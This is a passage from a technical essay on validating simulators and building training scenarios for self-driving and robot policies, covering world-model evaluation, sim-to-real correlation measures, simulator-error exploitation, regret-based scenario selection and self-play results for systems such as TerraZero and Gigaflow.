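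Oefinger and colleagues checked this with two driving world models, Vista and Epona. They gave each model 400 clips and commanded one of eight manoeuvres for each clip. A separate program then identified the manoeuvre and the car's path in the generated video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
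| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before that average exceeded half a lane (1.8 m) | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista looked slightly better than the other model but followed commands much worse. Both models were poor at following commands to start or stop, which is a serious fault in a simulator for testing emergency braking. Two models are too few to establish a general relationship, but they show that choosing a simulator by FVD can lead to the wrong choice.

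### Testing the dynamics

Engineers can also use logs to test the simulator's dynamics. They start the simulated robot where the real one started, feed it the recorded steering and speed commands, and measure how far the two paths drift apart. This test is easy to run, but it covers only the commands in the log. Oefinger and colleagues call this limitation the action-coverage gap. A world model trained on human driving has few examples of the results of actions that human drivers seldom take, but a policy in training may take those actions constantly.

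Matched runs avoid that restriction by starting the same policy from the same situation in the simulator and in reality, and letting it choose its own actions in both. Setting up matching situations is laborious. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a set of simulated tests for robot arms, would have needed real rooms with the same structures, textures and camera positions as its simulated ones, so it made the comparison on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings and a third failed in both. This is encouraging, but it covers only one task and three policies.

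The choice of starting situations also affects the result. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) uses 20 matched starts for each of four tasks, all from the conditions the world model was trained on. Agreement on these starts is only weak evidence of how accurate the simulator is for unfamiliar arrangements of objects.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*, Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2023) replaced parts of the simulation with real equipment step by step. They tested a steering policy first with a mathematical model, then with real hardware, then with the real vehicle connected to a simulation, and finally on a proving ground. If the simulated car starts to weave when the hardware is added, for example, engineers can check the hardware for a delay before testing the real car on a track.

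### Testing simulated road users

Replayed traffic behaves realistically only as long as the tested car does what the original car did because, as Waymo points out, recorded traffic does not respond to the car's actions. If the policy brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind may drive through the tested car. The simulated road users therefore have to react, and engineers have to test whether they react realistically.

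The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark, scores this realism by comparing statistics of simulated traffic with those of recorded traffic. Simulated agents can score highly and still have important faults. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya et al., 2025) notes that among the top entries of 2024, the best collision rate was about 4% and the best off-road rate was 1% to 2%. The people in the recorded traffic almost never collided or went off the road.

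Such errors can cause far more collisions in a safety test than the vehicle itself does. Suppose the vehicle causes a collision in 0.1% of simulated scenarios, and badly simulated traffic causes a collision in 4%. Engineers would have to sort through about 40 false alarms for every real fault.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained simulated road users by self-play, with penalties for colliding and leaving the road. In 10,000 unseen scenarios of nine seconds each, 0.44% of them collided and 0.31% left the road. They still crashed about once every 10 kilometres, compared with one estimate of once every 24,800 kilometres for human drivers in San Francisco. A low crash rate also doesn't make simulated drivers realistic. One that never crashes because it always gives way would make a poor test of merging, so engineers need to check both realism and reliability.

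### Why correct rankings do not give a failure rate

Many simulator papers report how well simulated scores correlate with real ones across several policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three measures. Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores fit a straight line, and becomes unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. Spearman correlation uses only the order of the policies. Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV) measures how serious the ordering mistakes are.

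To calculate MMRV, as *SimFoundry* (2026) describes, engineers compare each policy with the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. They take the largest difference in real scores for each policy, then average those differences over all the policies. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 75% and 40% of real runs. If the simulator swaps the first two, MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) / 3, or about 0.03. If it swaps the last two, MMRV is about 0.23, because someone relying on the simulator could pick a far worse policy.

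*RoboWorld* (2026), a learned simulator for robot policies, reached a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with a real-world leaderboard of eight policies. The comparison took 100 hours of GPU time. These correlations are strong evidence that the simulator can help developers choose between policies like these.

A simulator can have a high Pearson correlation and a low MMRV and still give the wrong failure rates. The correlation is 1 whenever the simulated score equals a + b × the real score, for any a and any positive b. Suppose three policies fail on 10%, 6% and 2% of real trips but only 5%, 3% and 1% of simulated trips. The correlation is 1 and MMRV is zero, yet the simulator halves every failure rate. If the limit were 1.5%, the third policy would meet it in simulation, at 1%, but exceed it on real trips, at 2%.

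*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* reports strong correlations between simulated and real scores on all four of its tasks, but some bias remains. The simulator's developers argue that it is still useful because a policy that does much better in simulation will probably do better in reality too. This helps in choosing between policies but doesn't give a policy's real failure rate. A correct ranking of very few policies is also weak evidence that a simulator can be used to choose between them, because a random ordering of three policies has a one in six chance of being correct.

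Rare failures make the problem worse. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 98% chance of completing 20 matched runs without failing, so the comparison will usually miss that failure. Engineers need real trials to correct a simulated failure rate, and enough of them to provide evidence about failures as rare as the limit they want to support.

### How training exploits simulator errors

Reinforcement learning makes simulator errors more harmful. The reward a policy earns in simulation equals the reward it would earn in reality plus an error. Training selects for the total, so it favours policies with large positive errors, even if the errors average zero across all possible policies. Voogd and colleagues call this simulation-optimisation bias, in which the controller exploits faults in the simulator and its performance is overestimated.

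For example, suppose a simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.7, but the real road is wet and has a coefficient of 0.5. A car approaches a bend and may find an obstacle 20 metres ahead when it gets round. The policy earns more reward for driving faster, as long as the car can stop in time. Ignoring reaction time, the stopping distance is v² / (2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s².

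In the simulator, the fastest safe speed is √(2 × 0.7 × 9.81 × 20), or 16.6 metres per second (about 60 km/h). Training pushes the policy towards that speed. On the real road, the car needs 28 metres to stop from that speed, so it hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h.

A cautious driver who takes the bend at 40 km/h needs 9 metres to stop in the simulator and 12.6 metres on the road. The same friction error does this driver no harm. It becomes dangerous only because the agent learns to use the whole safety margin in the simulator.

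Replaying human logs would probably not reveal the error. If the recorded drivers braked at 3 m/s², both road surfaces could supply the force and the simulated car would follow the real path exactly. The trained policy brakes at 6.9 m/s², while the wet road allows only 4.9. Engineers therefore need to repeat the dynamics tests with the manoeuvres that the trained policy uses. They can also vary the friction during training, which the next section covers.

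Too little friction in the simulator does less damage, because the policy would drive more slowly than necessary and lose some reward. If the simulator had too much friction on only one surface, such as cobbles, the policy could learn to prefer cobbled streets. The average friction error over all streets would hardly reveal the problem.

### Bounding the gap with mathematics

Engineers could design a cautious controller if they had an upper limit on the simulator's error for every situation. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, calculate a similar limit, but for the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator with random noise. They assume that the simulator is close to reality.

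Their simulation-gap function γ satisfies

|E[f̂ᵢ(x, u, w)] − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u).

Here x is the robot's current state and u is the command. The model predicts fᵢ as the next value of the i-th state variable, such as position, and the simulator produces f̂ᵢ with random noise w. E is the average over that noise. The limit can vary with the state and command, unlike a single number for the whole simulator.

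They calculate γ in three steps:

1. They choose sample states so densely that every possible state lies within a distance ε of one. For each sample and each command, they run the model once and the simulator many times.
2. They choose a simple type of formula for γ. An optimiser then finds the lowest version that still lies above every measured average gap, plus an allowance δ₁ for having averaged a limited number of runs.
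3. They raise the result by L × ε to cover the states between the samples, and by a second allowance, δ₂, for sampling error there.

The second step requires a limit M on the variance of the simulator's output. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the average of N runs differs from the true average by more than δ₁ is at most M / (δ₁²N). The third step requires smoothness, meaning that a small change in the starting state changes the result by at most a fixed multiple of that change. L combines these multiples. If a tiny change in the starting state determines whether a robot's wheel clears a kerb or catches it, L would be enormous or would not exist. Sangeerth and colleagues estimate both M and L from data, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

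They tested the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. From one starting point, an earlier controller that ignored the simulator's randomness hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs, while the new controller hit none in 1,000 runs. In a second test, with a simulated pendulum, the average of 1,000 runs with the new controller stayed inside the safe range, whereas the earlier controller had gone outside it.

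The paper states a 95.95% guarantee for the TurtleBot, but this applies to the average path, which can miss an obstacle that some individual runs hit. Applying the paper's formulas to its printed variance limits and allowances gives about 57%, so either a printed value is wrong or the guarantee is much weaker. The proof also handles the sampling error for one state and command at a time, which does not show that the limit holds for all of them at once.

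Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements against the real world to future work. The same inequality would work with a real robot in place of the simulator, but collecting the data would be very hard. The TurtleBot has 441 possible commands, and repeating each one 1,000 times from a single starting state would require 441,000 runs, which would take 51 days at ten seconds each.

### Generated events with no real example

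All these tests compare a simulation with something outside it. Waymo's simulated elephant can't be tested this way unless a Waymo car has encountered a real one. Oefinger and colleagues argue that this makes generated scenes harder to test than reconstructions, which engineers can at least partly check against the original recording.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for a world model. At L0 its scenes look realistic, and at L1 they respond to the policy's actions. At L2 the developers declare the conditions and the length of time for which the responses are valid, and the simulator rejects anything outside those limits. At L3 engineers can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or the policy. L4 requires a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes within the declared conditions, and only then would a simulated pass count as safety evidence.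 They have so far measured only parts of L0 to L2, and they concede that general methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs at L2 do not yet exist. L4 also relies on correlation, which is weak evidence for failure rates.

Driving recordings probably could not support a simulation of an elephant on a motorway, so these levels would exclude it from the safety evidence. Excluding a pass seems right, because the generated elephant may be wrong in a way that affects the result, such as how it shows up on lidar or how suddenly it turns. A failure is more useful because engineers can investigate it. If the simulated car brakes too late, they can put a large inflatable animal on a test track and see whether the real car does the same.

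*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) shows why passing tests proves little. Its example is a car trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, a street with an ambulance looks to the policy like one without, so the car confidently drives on instead of pulling over. The paper defines a simulated state as a blind spot if the policy's action is unacceptable in at least one real state that looks the same to the agent. No number of good outcomes can rule out a blind spot, since a single bad one is enough to establish it.

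Engineers can still validate parts of a generated event. They can measure how lidar reflects off a large animal at 50 metres and how the car brakes on a flooded surface. To test dashcam conversion, Waymo could give the model only the video from drives that its own cars recorded with both camera and lidar, then compare the generated lidar with the real readings.

They could also test the world model on a type of event that they do have on record. For example, they could remove every flooded road from its training data, have it generate floods, and compare these with the withheld recordings to learn how well it handles something it has not seen. This would be difficult with a model built on Genie 3, because the videos Genie 3 was originally trained on surely include floods. A good result would also be evidence only about floods, and they would still have to judge whether it applies to elephants.

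## Generating training scenarios and training the agent on them

Once engineers have a target distribution and a simulator that suits the task, they need a generator, a program that turns the description of the environment into specific scenarios. The generator's settings determine how often the agent encounters each condition, sometimes in unintended ways.

### The training loop

Scenario generation and training form one loop. In round k, the generator draws scenarios from a distribution qₖ and the agent acts on its current policy πₖ:

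1. Draw a batch of scenarios from qₖ. Each fixes the map, the conditions, the other road users and the agent's goal.
2. Run an episode in every scenario in parallel, and store the observations, actions and outcomes.
3. Compute the reward for each step, and from it the advantage, which is how much more reward followed an action than the critic predicted.
4. Update the policy with PPO, giving πₖ₊₁.
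5. At intervals, test the policy on held-out scenarios that never appear in training.
6. Revise the draw in the light of the results, giving qₖ₊₁, and return to step 1.

In simulators of this type, training updates the agent only after hundreds or thousands of parallel scenarios have filled a buffer with experience, according to *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026). TerraZero runs 32 environments with a total of 512 agents on each GPU. Its main driving policy trained on 16 GPUs, with 8,192 agents driving at once in 25.6-second episodes.

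The states in that buffer depend on the generator and the policy together:

dₖ(s) = Σₓ qₖ(x) · d(s | x, πₖ)

Here d(s | x, πₖ) is the share of time that the policy spends in state s when it starts from scenario x. Engineers set qₖ directly, but they influence d only through training.

Step 6 is optional, and the published TerraZero recipe omits it. Engineers who use it need two held-out sets. If they use results on the first set to choose which scenarios the agent practises, training gradually adapts to that set and the scores on it become too optimistic. They therefore have to leave the second set untouched until the end.

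### The distribution behind each kind of generator

**Log replay** starts each episode from a recorded moment, so starting situations occur as often as they do in the recordings, with the same biases. After that, the traffic no longer develops naturally. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* used 335,000 scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of drives in four cities. The policy controlled every vehicle, while pedestrians and cyclists kept to their recorded paths and could not react to a car that was not there in the recording. A human driver's recorded path also makes less sense once the surrounding traffic changes. Wu and colleagues report that replaying it scored only 82 out of 100 in a nuPlan test with reactive traffic.

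**Procedural generation** builds scenarios from rules, which determine how often each kind of scenario appears, even if nobody chose those frequencies deliberately. Procgen, a set of 16 simple games for testing agents, generally places objects uniformly over all valid positions, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021). A driving generator that spread cars evenly along lanes would put 2% of them on a main road with 2% of the total lane length, even if that road carried 20% of the real traffic.

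Discarding impossible placements shifts the frequencies again. Suppose a generator draws a bus 10% of the time and a car otherwise, and half of the buses and a tenth of the cars overlap something. If it discards each failed placement and draws a new vehicle, buses make up 5.8% of the traffic.

**Domain randomisation** varies the simulator's parameters between episodes so that the policy does not depend on one setting. Designers usually draw each parameter independently from a range. TerraZero multiplies four properties of each vehicle (throttle response, steering response, maximum acceleration and top speed) by factors between 0.5 and 1.5. If the draws are uniform and independent, each factor has a 40% chance of being within 20% of normal, and 2.6% of vehicles are that close to normal in all four properties. Real vehicles cluster around normal, and their properties are correlated. A loaded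 lorry is slow both to accelerate and to turn.

In self-play, the traffic drives as well or as badly as the current policy. Cornelisse and colleagues note that their agents behave randomly at first and crash often. Later the population drives well, and reckless drivers become scarce. To keep some reckless drivers, designers can give each agent its own reward weights and include them in the policy's input. Sisask and colleagues draw each driver's penalty for hitting another vehicle uniformly between 0 and 1, so about one driver in ten has a weight below 0.1 and little reason to avoid a crash. That proportion follows from the range they chose, which they did not derive from a count of reckless drivers in Tartu.

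**Generative models** learn from recordings and, unless steered otherwise, produce things about as often as they occur in those recordings. Wu and colleagues point out that Waymo's public recordings contain very few cyclists. A model trained on them can produce more cyclists on request, but how those cyclists behave is still based on the few recorded examples.

### How TerraZero builds a scene

TerraZero uses several of these methods together. From recorded data its reported policies take only the map, and the generator invents the rest of the scene:

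1. It draws a number of vehicles, which may exceed the number in the recording, and places them at low speed on lanes outside signalled junctions. If a vehicle overlaps another or is off the road, the generator tries again.
2. It gives each vehicle a size, the four control multipliers, a set of reward weights and a goal further along the road network. It hides the goal from 30% of vehicles, which then have to follow the road sensibly without one.
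3. It adds scripted road users: parked cars, crashed vehicles in one of four layouts, roadworks marked by cones, pedestrians at crossings and in the middle of the block, and cars that follow simple driving rules.
4. It starts the traffic lights, each with its own random timing.

The traffic lights in the default training set-up change independently, so crossing streets can both have a green light, which real junctions with working signals prevent. The simulator also includes a standard coordinated controller. Random lights may teach the policy not to rely on a green light, which would help when a signal fails or another driver ignores one, but they may also make it hesitate at normal junctions.

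A vehicle earns 1 point for reaching its goal at less than 3 metres per second. It loses 5 points for running a stop sign. For a collision, it loses between 0 and 3 points, depending on the driver's collision weight, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. A driver with a collision weight of 0.5 who hits another car at 5 metres per second therefore loses only 1 point, a fifth of the penalty for running a stop sign, though a crash can also end the run and prevent any later rewards.

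The policy starts with random weights and learns only from these rewards, without copying human drivers. Wu and colleagues built the generator to produce hard scenes and did not try to match how often such scenes occur on real roads, so a failure rate measured on them would not apply there.

### TerraZero's results

All of TerraZero's published results come from simulation. It scored 94.19 on Val14, the highest of the planners compared. Val14 is a set of nuPlan scenes in 14 common types, and its score combines safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored nearly as high, at 92.13. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* argues that lane-following with a collision check largely solves this benchmark, so a high score is weak evidence of skill in dealing with other drivers.

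InterPlan is harder because it alters nuPlan scenes to include roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and difficult overtaking. TerraZero scored 70.87, against 63.66 for the best earlier planner. InterPlan has only 80 scenarios, so that lead equals about six scenarios going from zero to full marks, but the same policy scored 71.31 on a larger set of 335. Most of the points it lost were for slow progress.

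Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to their generator, because InterPlan's situations resemble scenes that the policy practised. That is plausible, but the resemblance also limits what the result can show. Both benchmarks use traffic that follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead, and TerraZero's training scenes also contained such cars. The score shows that practising with roadworks and jaywalkers helps the policy handle them, but it is little evidence of how the policy would handle a hazard that nobody put into the generator.

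An ablation, in which researchers remove one component and train again, would show how much each part of the generator contributes. Wu and colleagues publish none for the scripted road users, the random signals or the control multipliers. What they do compare is the source of the maps. They trained five policies on different sources and tested each on Waymo's recordings and on individual nuPlan cities, with about 100 scenarios for each pairing:

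- Average realism ranged only from 0.720 to 0.731 across the five policies, and average safety from 0.722 to 0.740. The lowest of each belonged to a policy trained on just five synthetic towns.
- A policy trained only on American cities, where traffic keeps right, scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where it keeps left. A policy whose training included Singapore scored 0.748.
- Every policy had its lowest safety scores in Las Vegas, averaging 0.544, including the one trained only there.

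Wu and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from the randomisation and not from the choice of maps. The results support the claim about maps, but all five policies used the same randomisation, so the comparison can't show what it contributed.

They leave trials on physical vehicles to future work and expect that randomisation alone will not close the gap between simulated and real tyre friction, suspension and aerodynamics.

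### Gigaflow

TerraZero follows the pattern of Gigaflow, a self-play system (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025). *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) reports that Gigaflow trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, and describes a new policy trained in TerraZero for 2.4 billion kilometres. The table lists the differences between TerraZero and Gigaflow that Wu and colleagues report.

| | Gigaflow | TerraZero |
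|---|---|---|
| Maps | Stretched and skewed versions of one synthetic network | Real city maps for the main driving policy |
| Other road users | Copies of the policy and stationary obstacles | Copies, moving scripted users, roadworks and crash scenes |
| Motion | One model for every kind of road user | Separate models for cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians |
| Val14 | 93.8 | 94.19 |
| InterPlan | Not reported | 70.87 |
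| Realism of simulated traffic (2023 Waymo challenge) | 0.619 | 0.632 |

The systems score similarly on the two benchmarks they share. Training on a synthetic network was enough to score highly on val14's ordinary streets, which is consistent with TerraZero's own comparison, where map source had little effect.

Gigaflow's best-known result is more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, which include collisions and departures from the road. The evaluation used self-play, where every car drives by the same policy, so the result does not predict how far the policy would drive between crashes among human drivers.

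Other groups have found the results hard to reproduce. On one set of CARLA routes, Gigaflow scored 93 out of 100, while the better of the two Tartu policies scored 30. Sisask and colleagues trained networks about a tenth of the size on different maps, and CARLA's roads resemble Gigaflow's training maps far more than they resemble Tartu. Their reward also differed from Gigaflow's in having no penalty for failing to stop, because their map did not separate stop signs from yield signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24% it stopped to give way but in the wrong place, and in 14% it created a danger. The cars had mostly learned to yield, because collisions reduced their reward, but nothing in training had taught them to stop at an empty junction.

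### How far to randomise

The width of a range affects how the policy drives. The car at the wet bend in the previous section crashed because its simulator fixed the friction coefficient, μ, at 0.7, but the real value was 0.5.

Suppose engineers instead draw μ from a range, hide the value from the policy, and make collisions costly enough that the policy avoids them throughout the range. It then drives for the most slippery road in the range, and the same stopping-distance formula gives its speed:

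| Range of μ in training | Speed at the bend | On a wet road, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.3 | 16.6 m/s (60 km/h) | Hits the obstacle |
| 0.4 to 1.3 | 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) | Stops in time |
| 0.1 to 1.3 | 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) | Stops in time, but crawls on dry roads |

Sisask and colleagues used the first range. It stopped their cars from taking bends at impossible speeds, but it would not prevent this crash. The last range includes ice, so the policy drives more slowly on every road. With a smaller collision penalty, the policy might keep its speed up and accept crashes on the few icy roads. Its average reward could then look good even though it remained dangerous in winter.

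Engineers can avoid this trade-off by giving the policy the value as an input. TerraZero's policy receives its four control multipliers this way, so it can drive a sluggish vehicle differently from a responsive one. Using such a policy on a real vehicle requires a way to measure those values. Alternatively, a policy with memory could infer them from how the car responded to the last few commands. One of the two Tartu policies had such a memory, while the other received only current observations.

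The limits of randomisation should come from measurements of the real vehicle and road. Randomisation can't add an effect that the simulator lacks. If the simulator doesn't model the delay between a brake command and the brakes responding, varying friction won't prepare the policy for that delay.

### Conventions that only copies share

In self-play, agents can learn habits that work with copies of themselves but fail with anyone else. Suppose two delivery robots meet on a narrow pavement. They can pass if both step to their own left or both step to their own right. The reward is the same either way, so the habit they learn depends on chance. Robots that learn to step left will get past each other in every test, but will block people's way in a city where people step right.

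Scripted pedestrians can prevent this if they are present early. Let f be the share of a robot's meetings that are with scripted pedestrians, who always step right, and let q be the chance that a robot currently steps right. If a robot can't tell pedestrians from other robots, stepping right succeeds with probability f + (1 − f)q, and stepping left with probability (1 − f)(1 − q). With 20% scripted pedestrians, stepping right is better whenever q exceeds 37.5%, so robots that start out choosing at random learn to step right. Once every robot steps left, 20% is too few, because a robot that switched to stepping right would fail in 80% of its meetings. Switching would improve its success rate only if more than half of its meetings were with scripted pedestrians.

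Sisask and colleagues saw something similar when their cars drove among CARLA's scripted traffic. A car would pull out to pass another and meet an oncoming vehicle. Both braked before colliding, but then neither gave way. Wu and colleagues add scripted drivers to their training scenes partly to break the symmetry that arises when a policy trains only against copies of itself.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested for this more systematically by putting drivers into 1,000 busy scenes with different kinds of traffic. The scores below range from 0 to 100.

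| Driver under test | Traffic from the self-play policy | IDM traffic | Replayed human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| PDM, a rule-based planner | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| PDM and self-play combined | 59.4 | 48.5 | 41.7 |

The paper concludes that self-play policies overfit to their training opponents. The self-play policy lost 22% of its score in IDM traffic and 35% in replayed traffic. But PDM, which has no training opponents, lost 17% and 29%. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from traffic that is harder for any policy, especially replayed traffic, where the other cars can't react. Overfitting may explain only the rest. The self-play policy still did far better than PDM in every kind of traffic tested.

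### Choosing scenarios by regret

With fixed generator settings, the agent trains for many episodes on scenarios it already handles. Adaptive selection uses the agent's results to choose more useful scenarios.

Adversarial generation rewards the generator when the agent fails. This finds weaknesses, but the simplest way to make an agent fail is to give it an impossible task. Regret avoids that by comparing the agent with the best possible policy:

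regret(π, x) = V*(x) − V^π(x)

V^π(x) is the expected return of policy π in scenario x, and V*(x) is the highest expected return any policy could achieve in that scenario. In the example below, the delivery robot scores 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, so the expected returns are success rates. The last two columns show how often a generator would choose each scenario if it sampled in proportion to failure rate or to regret.

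| Scenario | Best possible | Robot now | Regret | Draws by failure | Draws by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open pavement | 100% | 98% | 2 points | 1% | 3% |
| Narrow gap between lampposts | 95% | 30% | 65 points | 41% | 97% |
| Path closed by a locked gate | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 58% | 0% |

When the generator selects scenarios by failure, the robot trains mostly on a locked gate, where it has nothing to learn. Selecting by regret instead concentrates training on the gap between the lampposts. Once the robot gets through that gap 94% of the time, the regret there falls to 1 point and the generator moves on to other scenarios.

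V* is unknown, so it has to be estimated. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, which does this with a second agent. A designer network builds a scenario, and both the protagonist and the antagonist attempt it. The designer's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, so it gets no reward for a locked gate that neither agent can pass. If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the protagonist nor the team of designer and antagonist can gain by changing strategy, the scenarios have the highest possible regret. In simulated tests, PAIRED's agents coped better with difficult new environments than agents trained with domain randomisation or purely adversarial generation.

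Later methods drop the designer network. Prioritised level replay generates scenarios at random, stores those with high estimated regret and reuses them in training, along with some that have not been used recently. ACCEL also makes small changes to stored scenarios, so difficulty increases gradually.

These estimates can be too low or too high. If the antagonist can't pass the lampposts either, the gap looks as impossible as the gate and drops out of training. Luck can make the estimate too high. Suppose a car pulls out of a garage too late to avoid in half of all runs, whatever the robot does, so the true regret is zero. If the estimate compares the antagonist's best result in four runs with the protagonist's average, the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. The scenario then appears to have 44 points of regret, and the generator keeps selecting it. Comparing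 both agents' averages over many runs corrects this but requires more simulation.

Regret also does not measure realism. A scenario in which a pedestrian sprints across the pavement at 12 metres per second may have high regret because the collision is avoidable, yet hardly anyone can run that fast. Engineers need to limit the generator to plausible speeds, sizes and positions, and check that each scenario can be solved. TerraZero's placement rules do part of this by requiring a collision-free start and a reachable goal. The CARLA routes used for the Tartu policies lacked such a check. One route began with the car in a collision, and in another a pedestrian appeared so close in front of the car that it had very little time to react.

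### Forgotten easy cases

Concentrating on hard cases can make an agent worse at easy ones. In the regret example, open pavement makes up only 3% of draws but 70% of the robot's real trips. A simple safeguard is to draw a fixed share of scenarios from the target distribution. If that share is 20%, open pavement rises to about 16% of draws.

TerraZero prioritises at a later stage, when selecting among stretches of driving it has already collected, and does not change how scenarios are drawn. It favours stretches with large advantages, whether positive or negative. The chance of selecting a stretch is proportional to its total absolute advantage raised to the power 0.85. For three stretches with totals of 10, 1 and 0.1, the chances are 86%, 12% and 2%.

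To offset this, the update gives rarely selected stretches more weight. After weighting, the three stretches contribute about 43%, 32% and 24% on average at the start of training, and their shares become more even later. But the routine stretch is rarely selected and heavily weighted when it is, so its effect is erratic. Stretches with unpredictable outcomes also keep a high priority, because they continue to produce large advantages even when the agent has nothing left to learn from them.

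This scheme can recover from some forgetting. If the policy starts failing on open pavement, the critic's predictions there become wrong, the advantages grow, and those stretches gain priority. If a generator has stopped producing open pavement, training yields no data that would reveal the failure.

An example from imitation learning shows how an average score can hide a decline in one category. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* reports scores for DrivoR, a camera-based driving network, before and after extra simulated scenes of recovery from mistakes were added to its training. Its average rose from 35.7 to 38.1 and its score on medium scenes rose from 34.6 to 50.3, but its score on easy scenes fell from 73.3 to 64.8. Engineers therefore need a fixed test for each category, including those the agent has already mastered.

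### Whether diversity produces generalisation

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, an early benchmark for how well agents generalise across environments. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the standard test, in which an agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, or on 500 harder levels for 200 million, and then plays levels from the generator's full range. PPO scores significantly lower on these than on its training levels in all 16 games. The easier version allows an average of 125,000 steps per training level, which gives an agent ample opportunity to learn the particular levels instead of the game.

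Procgen's new levels come from the same generator as its training levels. Generalizing is harder for a robot in a new city because the distribution of environments changes.

The 2026 work on driving from camera images faces a change of this kind. Earlier self-play policies act on information that few if any on-board sensors can supply, as *Pictura* (2026) points out. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* gets round this in three stages:

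1. A teacher learns by self-play from exact positions, over 25 billion agent-steps.
2. A student learns from simple rendered images. It drives, and the teacher supplies the path it would have taken from each situation the student reaches.
3. The student's image-processing layers learn to treat real camera images like the rendered ones, while its planning layers stay fixed.

Comparing three versions of one network gives a rough test of what diverse experience adds. After the image adaptation, all three drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings. The version that learned from fixed examples scored 18.6. The version that drove a single car in training, and so learned from situations it had got itself into, scored 30.1, and the full self-play version, which drove every car, scored 33.2. Most of the gain came from training the network on the results of its own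 actions. Self-play added the last 3.1 points, and part of that may reflect the larger number of examples, since every car in the scene supplied some.

A stronger self-play network averaged 38.5, against 35.7 for the same network trained by imitation. It did better in the medium scenes but worse in the easy and most extreme ones. In the extreme scenes, where other drivers try to cause a crash, it often gave way and got stuck, while the imitation-trained network tended to drive fast enough to escape. When the self-play network did collide, its average speed was 2.0 metres per second, compared with 5.3 for the imitation-trained network. HUGSIM's score doesn't reflect this difference well, although slower collisions are less dangerous for anyone the car hits.

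Xiong and colleagues reached a similar result with a TerraZero teacher. They trained a camera-based student to match it, using 1.83 million real images paired with descriptions of the scene, and the student equalled or beat earlier camera-based systems in HUGSIM. The training images came from nuPlan and the test streets came from another dataset, so the skill carried over to new recordings. They had to redefine two parts of the score because their policy plans only one action at a time, which makes comparisons with other papers less exact.

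Evidence conflicts on how well training carries over to new cities. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to imitate drivers in Boston and tested it on simulated Singapore streets, where it reached its goal in 42% of runs. After a billion steps of self-play on Singapore's map, with no recordings of Singapore drivers, selected versions reached it in 87% to 94%. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36% to 0.9%. Extra self-play in Boston helped much less, and the paper concludes that improvements from self-play are largely specific to the city where the agent practised.

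TerraZero's American-trained policy, by contrast, performed almost as well in Singapore. Differences in training could explain this. Wang and colleagues' Boston policy first learned by imitating people who drive on the right, and in their examples the imitation policy kept to the right in the new city. The Boston policy then trained on recorded scenes with a single fixed reward. TerraZero's policy did not start from imitation, and it trained with varied rewards, controls and starting positions. The measurements also differ. TerraZero's transfer scores cover realism and safety, so a car that stays safe but never reaches its destination could still score well. Settling the question would require training both kinds of policy on the same maps and counting how often each reaches its goal.

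In Wang and colleagues' main test, the policy also controlled every moving vehicle, so the 94% may partly depend on conventions that Singapore's drivers do not share. They retained some human behaviour by penalising the policy for departing from its imitation of Boston drivers. A policy trained by self-play from scratch reached its goals almost every time but drove less like the people in the recordings.

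None of these camera and new-city results comes from a moving vehicle. Real images make the HUGSIM tests harder than tests with exact positions, but a reconstructed street can't show how tyres or brakes respond. The physical evidence that the content of training scenes matters still comes from the delivery robot. It succeeded about four times as often on real pavements after training on streets rebuilt from video as after training on the same number of template-built scenes.

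## Measuring which conditions and states the training covered

The delivery robot trained on 160 scenes both times, but the results were very different, so the size of a training set is a poor guide to what it contains. Engineers need to know which conditions from their description of the environment appear in the set, and which of those the agent experienced.

### Ranges, bins and combinations

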